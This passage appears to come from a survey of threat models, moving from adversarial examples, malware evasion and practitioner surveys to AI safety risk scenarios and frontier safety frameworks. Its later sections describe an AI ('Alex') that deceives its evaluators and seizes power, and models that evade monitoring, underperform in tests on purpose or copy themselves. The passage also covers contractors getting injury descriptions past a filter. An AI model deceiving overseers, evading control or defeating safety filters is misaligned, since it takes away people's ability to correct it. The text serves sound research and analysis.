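An attacker needs almost no skill for this. Ten random tries per image cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20%. Following the gradient only lowered it to 63%, because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes and the search gets stuck on a low peak. This matters for the convention because Mądry and colleagues had based their case for projected gradient descent on the observation that, within a norm limit, searches from different starting points reach similar loss values.

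The last row of the table shows that Engstrom and colleagues could defend against rotations when they designed a defense for them. During training, they tried ten random rotations and shifts of each image and trained on the version the network handled worst. At test time, they had the network label several randomly rotated copies of each image and took a majority vote. They kept the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues but replaced the set of permitted changes.

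The usual reply to results like these, given by Rando and colleagues, is that withstanding small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. This is logically right, because an attacker who may rotate an image and also change its pixels slightly is at least as strong as one who may only change the pixels. But a necessary condition can be a poor training target. Against rotations, norm-bounded training helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but did far worse than ordinary training on MNIST. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single, easily defined type of change is probably not enough.

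### When the right answer changes

Even the claim that robustness within the limit is necessary holds only if changes within the limit are too small to alter the correct label. If a change turns a 3 into a 5 and the classifier still outputs "3", the classifier is too invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when the correct label changes.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that ordinary networks have this fault too. The researchers could change the content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without altering the network's internal response. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that training against norm-bounded changes makes the fault worse.

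*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with human judges. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it as far as the limit permitted. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the hand-made changes succeeded on 88% of theirs. At the more usual limit of 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%.

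They then tested several networks on the relabelled images. On the images made with a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the human labels 33% of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 never agreed with them.

The most striking case is a network whose developers had proved that it would label at least 87% of the MNIST test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with the human judges on 63% of the program's 100 images for that limit and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is valid, and the network did keep its original answer. But the proof defined "correct" as matching the label of the original image, and people no longer saw that digit in the changed image.

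This can happen with a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. A person could clearly see a new stroke drawn in a grey of 0.4, but the rounding would erase it.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the distance measure. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a clear picture of something else. If developers train a classifier with a limit below ε*(x), larger harmless changes may still fool it. If they train with a limit above ε*(x), they teach it to ignore a change that matters. A distance measure that always put images of the same thing closer together than images of different things would remove the dilemma. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the original classification problem, because a program with such a measure could label any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest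 known example.

It is less clear how much this matters at the usual limits for photographs. The examples they cite start at 16/255, where a cat can take on the look of a printed shower curtain, and at 25/255 on CIFAR-10, both well above the standard limits. But even MNIST networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones on the relabelled digits, so choosing a small ε doesn't remove the effect entirely. They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large changes, and they expected the same trade-off on photographs once such networks existed.

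### Birds and bicycles

Some of the people most associated with norm-bounded attacks tried to replace them. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a contest with no limit on how much an image could be changed. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have full access to it and could submit any picture, as long as every human judge agreed that it was obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle. The defence would fail if the classifier made a single confident mistake.

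A classifier could abstain on any picture from an attacker. To stop it from abstaining on everything, it also had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Half the prize money would go to the first defence that survived 90 days after the organisers offered a reward for breaking it.

These rules are as exact as a norm limit, in that everyone can agree on whether an attack has succeeded. They also cover rotations, drawn lines and unaltered pictures. But people have to judge every attack, so Brown and colleagues planned to accept only ten a day from each team. A researcher using a norm limit can test thousands of images overnight without human judges.

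The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that made small changes to pixels and one that rotated and shifted the picture. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% on all three. The project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, still lists the submission as under review and the full contest as being prepared for launch. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the project's entry in the software index Good First Issue.

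### A toy problem

Gilmer and colleagues exempted from their objection research on small changes that had motives other than security, such as understanding why networks generalise as they do. They suggested that much of the defence literature should be presented as machine learning research, without the claim about security. Goodfellow added in a footnote that work on small changes is useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, and that it might matter for security later.

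This is probably the best defence of the convention, and it fits the history. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions were to train models directly against the norm-bounded attack, and these didn't seem to carry over. Evaluation was also harder than it had seemed, since many of the reported results turned out to be wrong.

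Gilmer and colleagues recommended that researchers who want to improve security start from a real system and the attacks people actually make on it. As an easier substitute, they suggested collecting several families of changes that preserve an image's content, training on some and testing on the rest. This would at least show whether a defence works against a kind of change its developers hadn't prepared for.

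Research on norms has continued despite these objections. Two examples from 2026 are *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, the second of which cites Sharif and colleagues' study.

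## Comparing the research attacker with practice, 2018 to 2026

Gilmer and colleagues had argued, mostly from examples, that real attackers would find easier methods than making tiny changes to pixels. Other researchers then looked for evidence. They asked companies which attacks worried them and what outsiders could do to their models, and they searched the records of detectors in use for signs of attack.

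### What companies feared

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security. Everyone agreed that AI security mattered to their business, but only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 did nothing to secure their models. One analyst, who worried mainly about malware and targeted phishing emails, said these attacks looked "futuristic".

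Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning (tampering with the training data), six chose theft of the model, and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as an altered stop sign. The researchers suggested that poisoning ranked high because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to write racist posts, and that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no cars or drones. The sample over-represented security-sensitive fields and included no startups, so companies in general were probably even less prepared.

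### Phishing pages with blurry logos

These answers show what companies feared, which may differ from what attackers do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked at the attackers themselves in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Some of the team worked at Meta and Norton, which deal with such attackers every day.

They described how Facebook stops spam with four layers of defence. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, the access layer for fake or stolen accounts, and the activity layer for accounts that behave unlike ordinary users. Only the application layer examines the content, using the kind of deep network that most papers attack. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The automation layer is meant to stop attackers like Lowd and Meek's spammer, who sends message after message to see what gets through.

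A security company also gave the researchers the logs of a commercial detector that recognises phishing pages by their appearance. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of them before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. Of these 100 pages, the phishers had restyled the impersonated company's name on 25, blurred its logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

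The paper's title goes further than this evidence supports. The researchers examined only pages that the detector was unsure about. An attacker using gradients would try to make the detector confidently wrong, and a page that did so would not have been in that sample. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but only weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged in their conference talk that they could not yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

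They also questioned the habit of measuring an attack's effort by its number of queries. In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page and detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The top two finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, partly because they waited to see how few queries their rivals needed. The person who came third finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated its queries, which would have taken little human effort. A phisher in a hurry would do better to copy the third or fourth team than the top two.

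Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. In 63% the experiments used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. A fifth of the papers tested a real system. More than a quarter never mentioned economics, and only three gave a cost in dollars. The team recommended that a threat model cover every component of the system and estimate costs for both the attacker and the defender.

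### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the assumptions behind six kinds of attack with the systems companies run. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered their questionnaire, though 70 skipped some questions. The table shows how often outsiders had the access each attack needs.

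| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed | Share of systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning | Makes the model less accurate | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Plants a pattern that later triggers a chosen answer | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Gets an altered input misclassified | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | The same | Inputs | 34.6% |
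| Model stealing | Copies what the model does | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out properties of the training data | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six attacks are relevant in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more access than is realistic. The tests of image defences assumed a white-box attacker, who could have attacked about one system in 25.

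The direct figure for poisoning understates the danger, because an attacker can plant material on public websites where a company later collects its training data. About 30% of the practitioners used no public data for training, and another 20% took less than 10% of their data from public sources. Fewer than 11% took between 10% and 30%, yet 13 of 16 poisoning papers assumed that the attacker could alter a share in that range. An attacker who needs only 5% of the data would have enough public data in about 41% of cases.

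The practitioners' limits on queries also varied widely. Of those surveyed, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range used in 8 of 11 black-box evasion papers. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the owner allows more, so by the survey's figures it is possible against about 24% of the systems. Cutting the requirement to a few dozen queries would raise that share to at most 44%.

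These are practitioners' own reports, mostly from Europe and North America, and they cover only the routes into a system that the practitioners know about. Attackers may use other routes, and Grosse and colleagues note that the real exposure may be higher. They also found no correlation between what a practitioner knew about AI security and how much access outsiders had.

### An altered program still has to run

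Surveys can show that researchers gave the attacker too much access. Research on malware revealed that they also let the attacker make changes that nobody could carry out. A malware detector examines a list of numbers, x = φ(z), which a function φ computes from the program z. The numbers record, for instance, which permissions the program requests. Many attacks searched for a small change δ that would make the detector label x + δ harmless. But an attacker has to distribute a working program, and there may be none that φ turns into x + δ.

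Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore required the attacker to find a series of edits T to the program itself, such that the detector labels φ(T(z)) harmless. They asked researchers to specify four constraints on T:

- which edits the attacker can make, for example adding code but not removing it;
- which tests the edited program must pass to show that it still does its job;
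- what would make it look plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which ordinary processing it must survive, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

An earlier attack on Android malware detectors failed the last of these. It added entries to the file where an app declares its permissions, and a defender could remove those entries by checking which permissions the app used.

Real edits also change features that the attacker didn't intend to change. Suppose a detector blocks apps with a positive score, a malicious app scores 2, and displaying a map lowers the score by 3. If the attacker could simply set "displays a map" to 1, the score would fall to −1 and the app would get through. In practice, the attacker has to copy map code from another app, and that code also requests the user's location (+1) and opens a network connection (+0.5). The score is then 0.5, so the detector still blocks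 the app. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features.

Their own attack transplants working code from one app into another. In experiments on about 170,000 Android apps, it evaded both a well-known detector and a version hardened against attack, taking a few minutes per app on average. The attacker's capability here is a set of edits that leave the program working, and a limit on the distance between x and φ(T(z)) matters much less. The attacker is weaker because every edit has to work, but stronger because there is no ε to prevent many edits.

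### Counting the queries that raise an alarm

A black-box attacker who tests altered pictures on a social network's filter takes a risk each time the filter recognises one as banned, because the network may suspend the account. Uploading harmless pictures carries almost no risk. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore proposed measuring an attack by

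cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier labels as bad, and c_flagged is much larger than c₀. They found that existing attacks did badly on this measure. To fool an ImageNet classifier within the usual sort of ℓ∞ limit, 8/255, the most economical attack typically needed only 328 queries, but the classifier flagged 244 of them. For every attack they tried, it flagged at least half.

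The reason is that most of these attacks repeatedly search for the point where the classifier's decision changes. Suppose an attacker has a banned picture and a heavily altered version that the filter accepts, and wants to locate this point to within a thousandth of the distance between them. Halving the interval each time takes about ten queries, of which the filter flags about five. Moving from the accepted picture towards the banned one in small steps takes about 500 queries on average, but the filter flags only the last one. If each flag is as bad for the attacker as 1,000 extra queries, halving is equivalent to about 5,010 queries and stepping to about 1,500. If each flag is only as bad as ten extra queries, the totals are about 60 for halving and 510 for stepping.

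Using more refined versions of this idea, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. But their stealthiest ℓ2 attack avoided at most 45% of the flagged queries and needed at least 350 times as many unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes attacks that trade off flagged queries against unflagged ones instead of only avoiding flagged ones, and reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

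This correction changes how many attempts an attacker can afford but keeps the norm limit on changes to each picture. Pierazzi and colleagues instead changed which alterations are allowed and put no price on queries.

### Whether ordinary controls are enough

If real attackers meet bans, query limits and human reviewers before they defeat the model, a company might do better to improve those than to train a robust model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies are in this position. Their break-even calculation resembles the earlier one for CIFAR-10, but they assumed that a robust model does equally well on attacked and ordinary inputs. If an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of inputs are attacks and every error costs the same, a robust model that is less accurate by z is better only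 when

z < A · p.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to do as well overall. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks lost much more accuracy than that. Raff and colleagues also estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

As in the earlier calculation, the answer changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If they do ten times the damage, the robust model's accuracy could fall to about 86%. Raff and colleagues accept that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has already moved abroad.

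Raff and colleagues' alternatives are mostly familiar from other areas of security. A company can require a credit card before anyone may query the model, retrain every few months so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of the model's decisions. It can also add a cryptographic signature to each training example and label to reveal later tampering, but signatures don't help against data that an attacker planted before the company collected it. Raff and colleagues nevertheless rated poisoning by outsiders "unrealistic", which is hard to reconcile with the amount of public data that Grosse and colleagues found in training sets.

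They rated white-box attacks "impractical", but evasion by attackers with limited knowledge "realistic". They recommended robust models when thieves have already taken a company's data, or when the company has to give its model to users who can take it apart. The ad-blockers that Tramèr and colleagues defeated are an example of the second case.

Eykholt and colleagues also wanted researchers to consider the whole system, and blamed their failure to do so on the way papers are reviewed. They argued that reviewers expect a defence to survive attacks that nobody has invented yet, but accept an attack with only a vague account of how anyone would carry it out. In the attack on hospital records, the attacker needed to hide one improper request among others. When the attacker had the complete access logs, the improper request escaped detection 77% of the time and the covering requests 100% of the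 time. With 30% of the logs, the improper request escaped 70% of the time and the covering requests 25%. Anyone who could see all the logs would probably belong to the hospital's technical staff, and could bypass the detector.

Part of this double standard is justified. Someone who proposes a defence claims that it will stop every attack within the threat model, so one successful attack refutes the claim. One success is also enough to show that a weakness exists, which is all that someone proposing an attack needs to show. But a researcher who says the attack endangers hospitals is also making a claim about access and opportunity, which needs its own evidence.

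### A shared vocabulary

Researchers described attackers in inconsistent terms, which made the attackers hard to compare across papers. Apruzzese and colleagues found that a "white-box" attacker knew the training data in one paper but not in another, and that one paper's "grey-box" attacker matched another paper's "white-box" attacker. They proposed dropping these terms and stating, for each component of the system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero.

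Fenaux and Kerschbaum tried to make comparisons between attackers exact by borrowing the idea of an oracle from cryptography. They represented each thing an attacker might know as an oracle, and ranked one oracle above another if an attacker could work out the second's answers from the first's. Someone with a model's parameters can calculate its scores, and someone with the scores can read off the labels, but not the other way round. Knowledge of the training data has a separate ranking, so some attackers can't be ranked against each other. Their survey of published attacks suggested that knowing the training data or procedure can largely make up for having no access to the model.

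Official taxonomies were less ambitious. The US standards agency published the second edition of its taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, in 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and still uses white-box, black-box and grey-box to describe knowledge. For generative models, it adds misuse to the older goals of breaking a system's availability, integrity or privacy.

MITRE ATLAS is closer to the engineers' idea of threat modeling. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of conventional computer attacks. Kumar and colleagues had asked for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning modelled on ATT&CK, and ATLAS is MITRE's version. It divides an attack into stages, called tactics. Evasion and poisoning are among the middle stages, and the catalogue also covers the reconnaissance and access that many papers take for granted.

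ATLAS includes case studies of attacks on real systems, but the attacker doesn't have to be a criminal. Raff and colleagues excluded cases that lacked independent documentation or needed only human effort, and added some well-known research attacks, which left eight to examine. In one, researchers found that they could get malware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text that the product associated with harmless files, and they reported this to the company. The good-word attack had used the same method against spam filters some fifteen years earlier. In another case, researchers copied a translation service for a single pair of languages. Copying all its pairs would have meant repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, which might take as much effort as building a translation service.

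### Whether attackers have caught up

Recent work gives little sign that criminals have adopted the methods in research papers. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, attacks reported to succeed more than 95% of the time with under 1,000 queries do worse against commercial cloud services, because common mistakes in the experiments had exaggerated their efficiency. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can neither inspect nor freely query. But it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the absence of such attacks in the wild, so the paper adds no new evidence that attackers' habits have stayed the same.

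Defenders may not find much comfort in this. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the point about gradients by describing an attacker who doesn't use them. The study's own attack uses gradients to decide which parts of a file to change, then tries many candidates and keeps the best. An attacker without gradients could pick the candidates at random and otherwise proceed in the same way. Gradients make the weakness faster to find, but an attacker with enough attempts could also find it by trial and error.

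## What AI safety researchers mean by a threat model, 2016 to 2026

A weakness that an attacker could find by trial and error can also show up by accident if a system handles enough inputs. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI from causing serious harm, worry about accidents as well as attacks, and about AI systems that might work against their own developers. They have applied security vocabulary to all three. They use "threat model" to mean an imaginary adversary used in training, a story of how AI might cause a catastrophe, a way a particular kind of person could do harm with a model's help, or a description of the model itself as an opponent.

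### An adversary with nobody behind it

Paul Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), he defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that even one occurrence would be unacceptable. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Ordinary training can't reliably prevent this, because training improves the car's performance on the situations it meets in training, and the car may not meet the dangerous one until it is on the road.

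In Christiano's set-up, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developer can show any transcript, even an invented one, to a judge who decides whether it is catastrophic. In real use, the developer has no time to ask the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

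With unlimited computing power, the developer could run the agent in every possible environment and train it on every catastrophe that occurred. Christiano suggested approximating this search with a second program that acts as the environment.

1. B chooses what the agent observes and the agent responds, until they have produced a transcript.
2. If the judge calls the transcript catastrophic, B wins. The developer trains the agent on it with a reward of −1, rewards B, and starts the count again.
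3. Once B has lost N games in a row, the agent goes through one real episode.

The hope is that if B can't cause a catastrophe on purpose, the real world won't cause one by chance. A year later, Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers in the same sort of way, with ε limiting what the attacker could do. B needs a limit too because, as a commenter on Christiano's post observed, if the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, B can always win by presenting a disaster that no action would have prevented. Christiano's judge is meant to avoid this by condemning a transcript only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. The plausibility requirement therefore limits B as ε limits the attacker on an image classifier, but much less precisely. Christiano saw serious problems with the method and didn't expect it to be enough on its own.

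In 2022 a team at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, tried adversarial training on a small scale. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, explained why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Following Christiano, he divided alignment into two problems, judging whether an action was good and avoiding catastrophes. To study the second problem separately, the team needed a task in which people could easily recognise a catastrophe.

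In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used story-writing as their test task. A language model added a sentence to a three-sentence passage, and a classifier had to reject the new sentence if it described a character being injured. They counted any injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe. They trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, most of which contained no injuries, and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each.

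In the first round, contractors wrote passages by hand that contained an injury but the classifier scored as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The highlighting used gradients, so the contractors had some of a white-box attacker's advantages without needing to understand the classifier.

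After all three rounds, the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure had risen from 20 minutes against the original classifier to 44 when working by hand, and from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant. But one person with the tool could still defeat the filter in under half an hour on average, so it was far from never failing.

The training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. The team set both classifiers to be very strict, so that they rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which hardly affected the quality of the stories. Of 2,447 ordinary passages with injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two. Two failures show only that the true rate is probably between 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000, and people had to label about 100,000 passages to find even these. Deliberate search is useful for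 such rare failures, as the guide by Carlini and others had argued, but nobody knows how the contractors' 26 minutes relate to the chance of a failure in ordinary use. Contractors deliberately try strange wordings that a story-writing model might produce very rarely or never.

Nobody was attacking this filter, but the adversary still had a defined goal, knowledge and powers. The contractors had to get a description of an injury past the filter, could see its score, and could write whatever they liked. Ziegler and colleagues contrasted this freedom with most work on images, where a norm limits how much the adversary can change the input.

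### Scenarios with a development model and a risk model

*The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides by Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind, uses the term differently, to mean an explanation of how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe (one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). Shah divided this kind of risk scenario into two parts. A development model describes how people come to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which Shah used loosely for any powerful AI system), and a risk model describes how that system then leads to catastrophe.

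Shah's examples show why both parts matter. In one familiar scenario, an AI system pursues a fixed goal as effectively as possible, and so tries to gain power and resources and to avoid being switched off. This is a risk model, and it suggests remedies, such as building systems that pursue their goals less relentlessly. But without a development model, nobody can say how likely such a system is. The prediction that AGI will come from language models is a development model without a risk model. It may well be right, but it doesn't explain what would go wrong or what to do about it.

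Shah's own scenario combined the two. Developers train neural networks on many kinds of task, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for example through a pandemic, and an AI system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. Shah thought the development half more likely than not. Shah listed adversarial training to look for such cases in advance as one remedy, so a scenario like this can be a reason for an experiment like Redwood's. Shah also thought the field did not yet have compelling examples of either kind of model.

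DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) collected ten scenarios from several writers and sorted them by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe. The technical causes are specification gaming, where the developers' feedback rewards behaviour they didn't want, and goal misgeneralisation, where the feedback is correct but the system competently pursues a different goal in new situations. The path to catastrophe is either a system that seeks power or an interaction among many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. Eight of the ten scenarios end with power-seeking, and five of those involve both technical causes.

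Ajeya Cotra's scenario, which the review puts among those five, has an unusually explicit development model. A company trains a model called Alex, first to predict large amounts of data and then to do many kinds of work that human evaluators rate. Cotra assumes that companies are racing each other, that this method is enough to produce AI that can advance science, and that companies take only the most obvious precautions against an AI takeover.

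In the risk model, training on evaluators' ratings makes Alex appear well behaved to the evaluators and also makes it a capable planner with long-term goals. Alex learns that it is a machine learning model, how the company trained it, and how its evaluators think. It can then earn higher ratings by deceiving the evaluators while appearing honest. Later the company deploys many copies of Alex to do research, and human control weakens. Taking power, rather than behaving well, then serves Alex's goals.

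In the review's terms, specification gaming occurs when the evaluators reward deception. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if Alex then pursues a goal that training never tested, rather than high ratings. Cotra allows for either goal because both would give Alex a reason to seek power.

Cotra's scenario contains counterparts to an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, but it treats them differently from a security threat model:

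| | White-box attacker on an image classifier | Alex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Assumed: a wrong label | Explained: training produces it |
| Knowledge | Assumed: everything about the classifier | Explained: Alex learns how its training and evaluators work |
| Capability | Changes of at most ε | Creative planning by many copies, with no exact limit |
| Defender | May choose any defence | Assumed to take only obvious precautions |

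Carlini and Wagner didn't have to explain why anyone would attack their detectors, but Cotra has to explain why an AI system would develop such a goal, because whether it would is the main point in dispute. The last row is also unusual because Cotra assumes a weak defence and describes what might follow. A security threat model leaves the choice of defence open, so that people can test different defences against the same attacker. If a company takes stronger precautions, Cotra's scenario no longer applies to it, but that doesn't refute the scenario.

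For this reason people argue about the probability of a risk scenario instead of trying to break it. The review describes a report by Joseph Carlsmith that divides the argument for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims, each conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith multiplied their probabilities and got about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. The result is sensitive to small disagreements, since raising all six probabilities from 60% to 70% raises the product from 4.7% to 11.8%. The review notes that people may be reluctant to assign any claim a probability near 100%, which would make the product too low.

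The review judged scenarios by whether they helped researchers choose projects, which created a tension over how much detail a scenario should have. It criticised Carlsmith's scenario for having no development model, which made it hard to derive concrete research questions. But it suggested that the particular training method in Cotra's scenario might be an unnecessary detail, since any method that produced a competent planner would pose a similar threat. A security threat model is supposed to include every attacker that matters, whereas a risk scenario describes one course of events and becomes less likely with each added detail.

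DeepMind's alignment team later described its own development model and risk model in *DeepMind alignment team's strategy* (2023). In the development model, the AI is a scaled-up version of existing models, trained further with human feedback. In the risk model, which is close to Cotra's, deception hides the danger and decision-makers understand it too late. The team considered this the most likely way for misaligned AI to cause an existential catastrophe, if one happened, but was unsure how likely it was overall.

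Some scenarios have no adversary, so there is no attacker whose goals and knowledge can be described or whose attacks a system must withstand. In one by Andrew Critch, companies automate one kind of job after another because those that don't will lose to their competitors. Eventually the automated companies use up resources that people need to survive, and nobody can stop them. Competition leads to this outcome whichever companies take part and whichever jobs they automate first.

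### Whom a model might help

AI companies use "threat model" in a narrower sense when deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Anthropic published the first policy for such decisions in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

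Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how a threat model leads to a threshold. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for each. That set becomes the threshold, and the company tests new models to see how close they are to it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the first step for deliberate misuse, which is to consider what a model can do, what kinds of people might use it to cause harm, and what they would do with it.

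In such an account, the attacker is also the person the model helps. The relevant quantity is uplift, or how much more that person can do with the model than without it. Suppose 1,000 novices would attempt a certain attack, and a model raises their chance of success from zero to 0.1%. That adds one expected success. If ten experts would also attempt it, and the model raises their chance from 10% to 15%, that adds half an expected success. With twenty experts, the two groups would add the same number of successes. Which people to guard against therefore depends on how many would try, which no test of the model can measure.

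The best policy can also depend on who the attackers are. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, gave the example of biological weapons. If the worry is terrorists, releasing a model for anyone to download seems dangerous. But a state weapons programme would have capable AI anyway, so an open release might help the defenders more than it helps the state.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is fairly precise about the people involved, at least for biological and chemical weapons. It covers several kinds of severe harm, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its top two tiers are roughly as follows.

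| Tier | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The model helps a novice make a known threat | The model helps a small organisation attack on a larger scale | The model does an expert's work and can reliably evade monitoring |
| 3 | The model helps an expert create a new threat, or carries out the whole process itself | The model attacks well-defended systems with little or no human help | The model outperforms experts, and monitors can't rule out that it is evading control |

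OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This specifies a person, a task and a baseline, so different testers could attempt the same measurement. They might still disagree about the result, because the help has to be "meaningful", and OpenAI makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence.

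Anthropic has been more specific about who might steal a model. According to the update history in Anthropic (2026), the company narrowed one of its security standards in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The standard makes clear which attackers Anthropic was not promising to stop, though critics may think it too low. In March 2025 Anthropic also added a threshold for models that might help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has since rewritten the policy, and in May 2026 it also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better fit "the threat model of concern", where "threat model" means an account of how the harm would come about.

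Google DeepMind's general definition of misuse refers only to "threat actors", but its security measures are more specific. The April 2026 version of its framework added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes.

A company can also suspect a danger before it has a threat model for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists capabilities that might lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI says it is still developing threat models for them. These capabilities include a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, and to underperform on purpose in tests. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI says a full study would need classified information.

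### The model as an insider

In OpenAI's table, people do less in the higher tiers, and under loss of control the model acts on its own. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse, it is a user who instructs the AI to cause harm that its developer doesn't want, while in misalignment it is the AI itself, which knowingly causes such harm without being told to.

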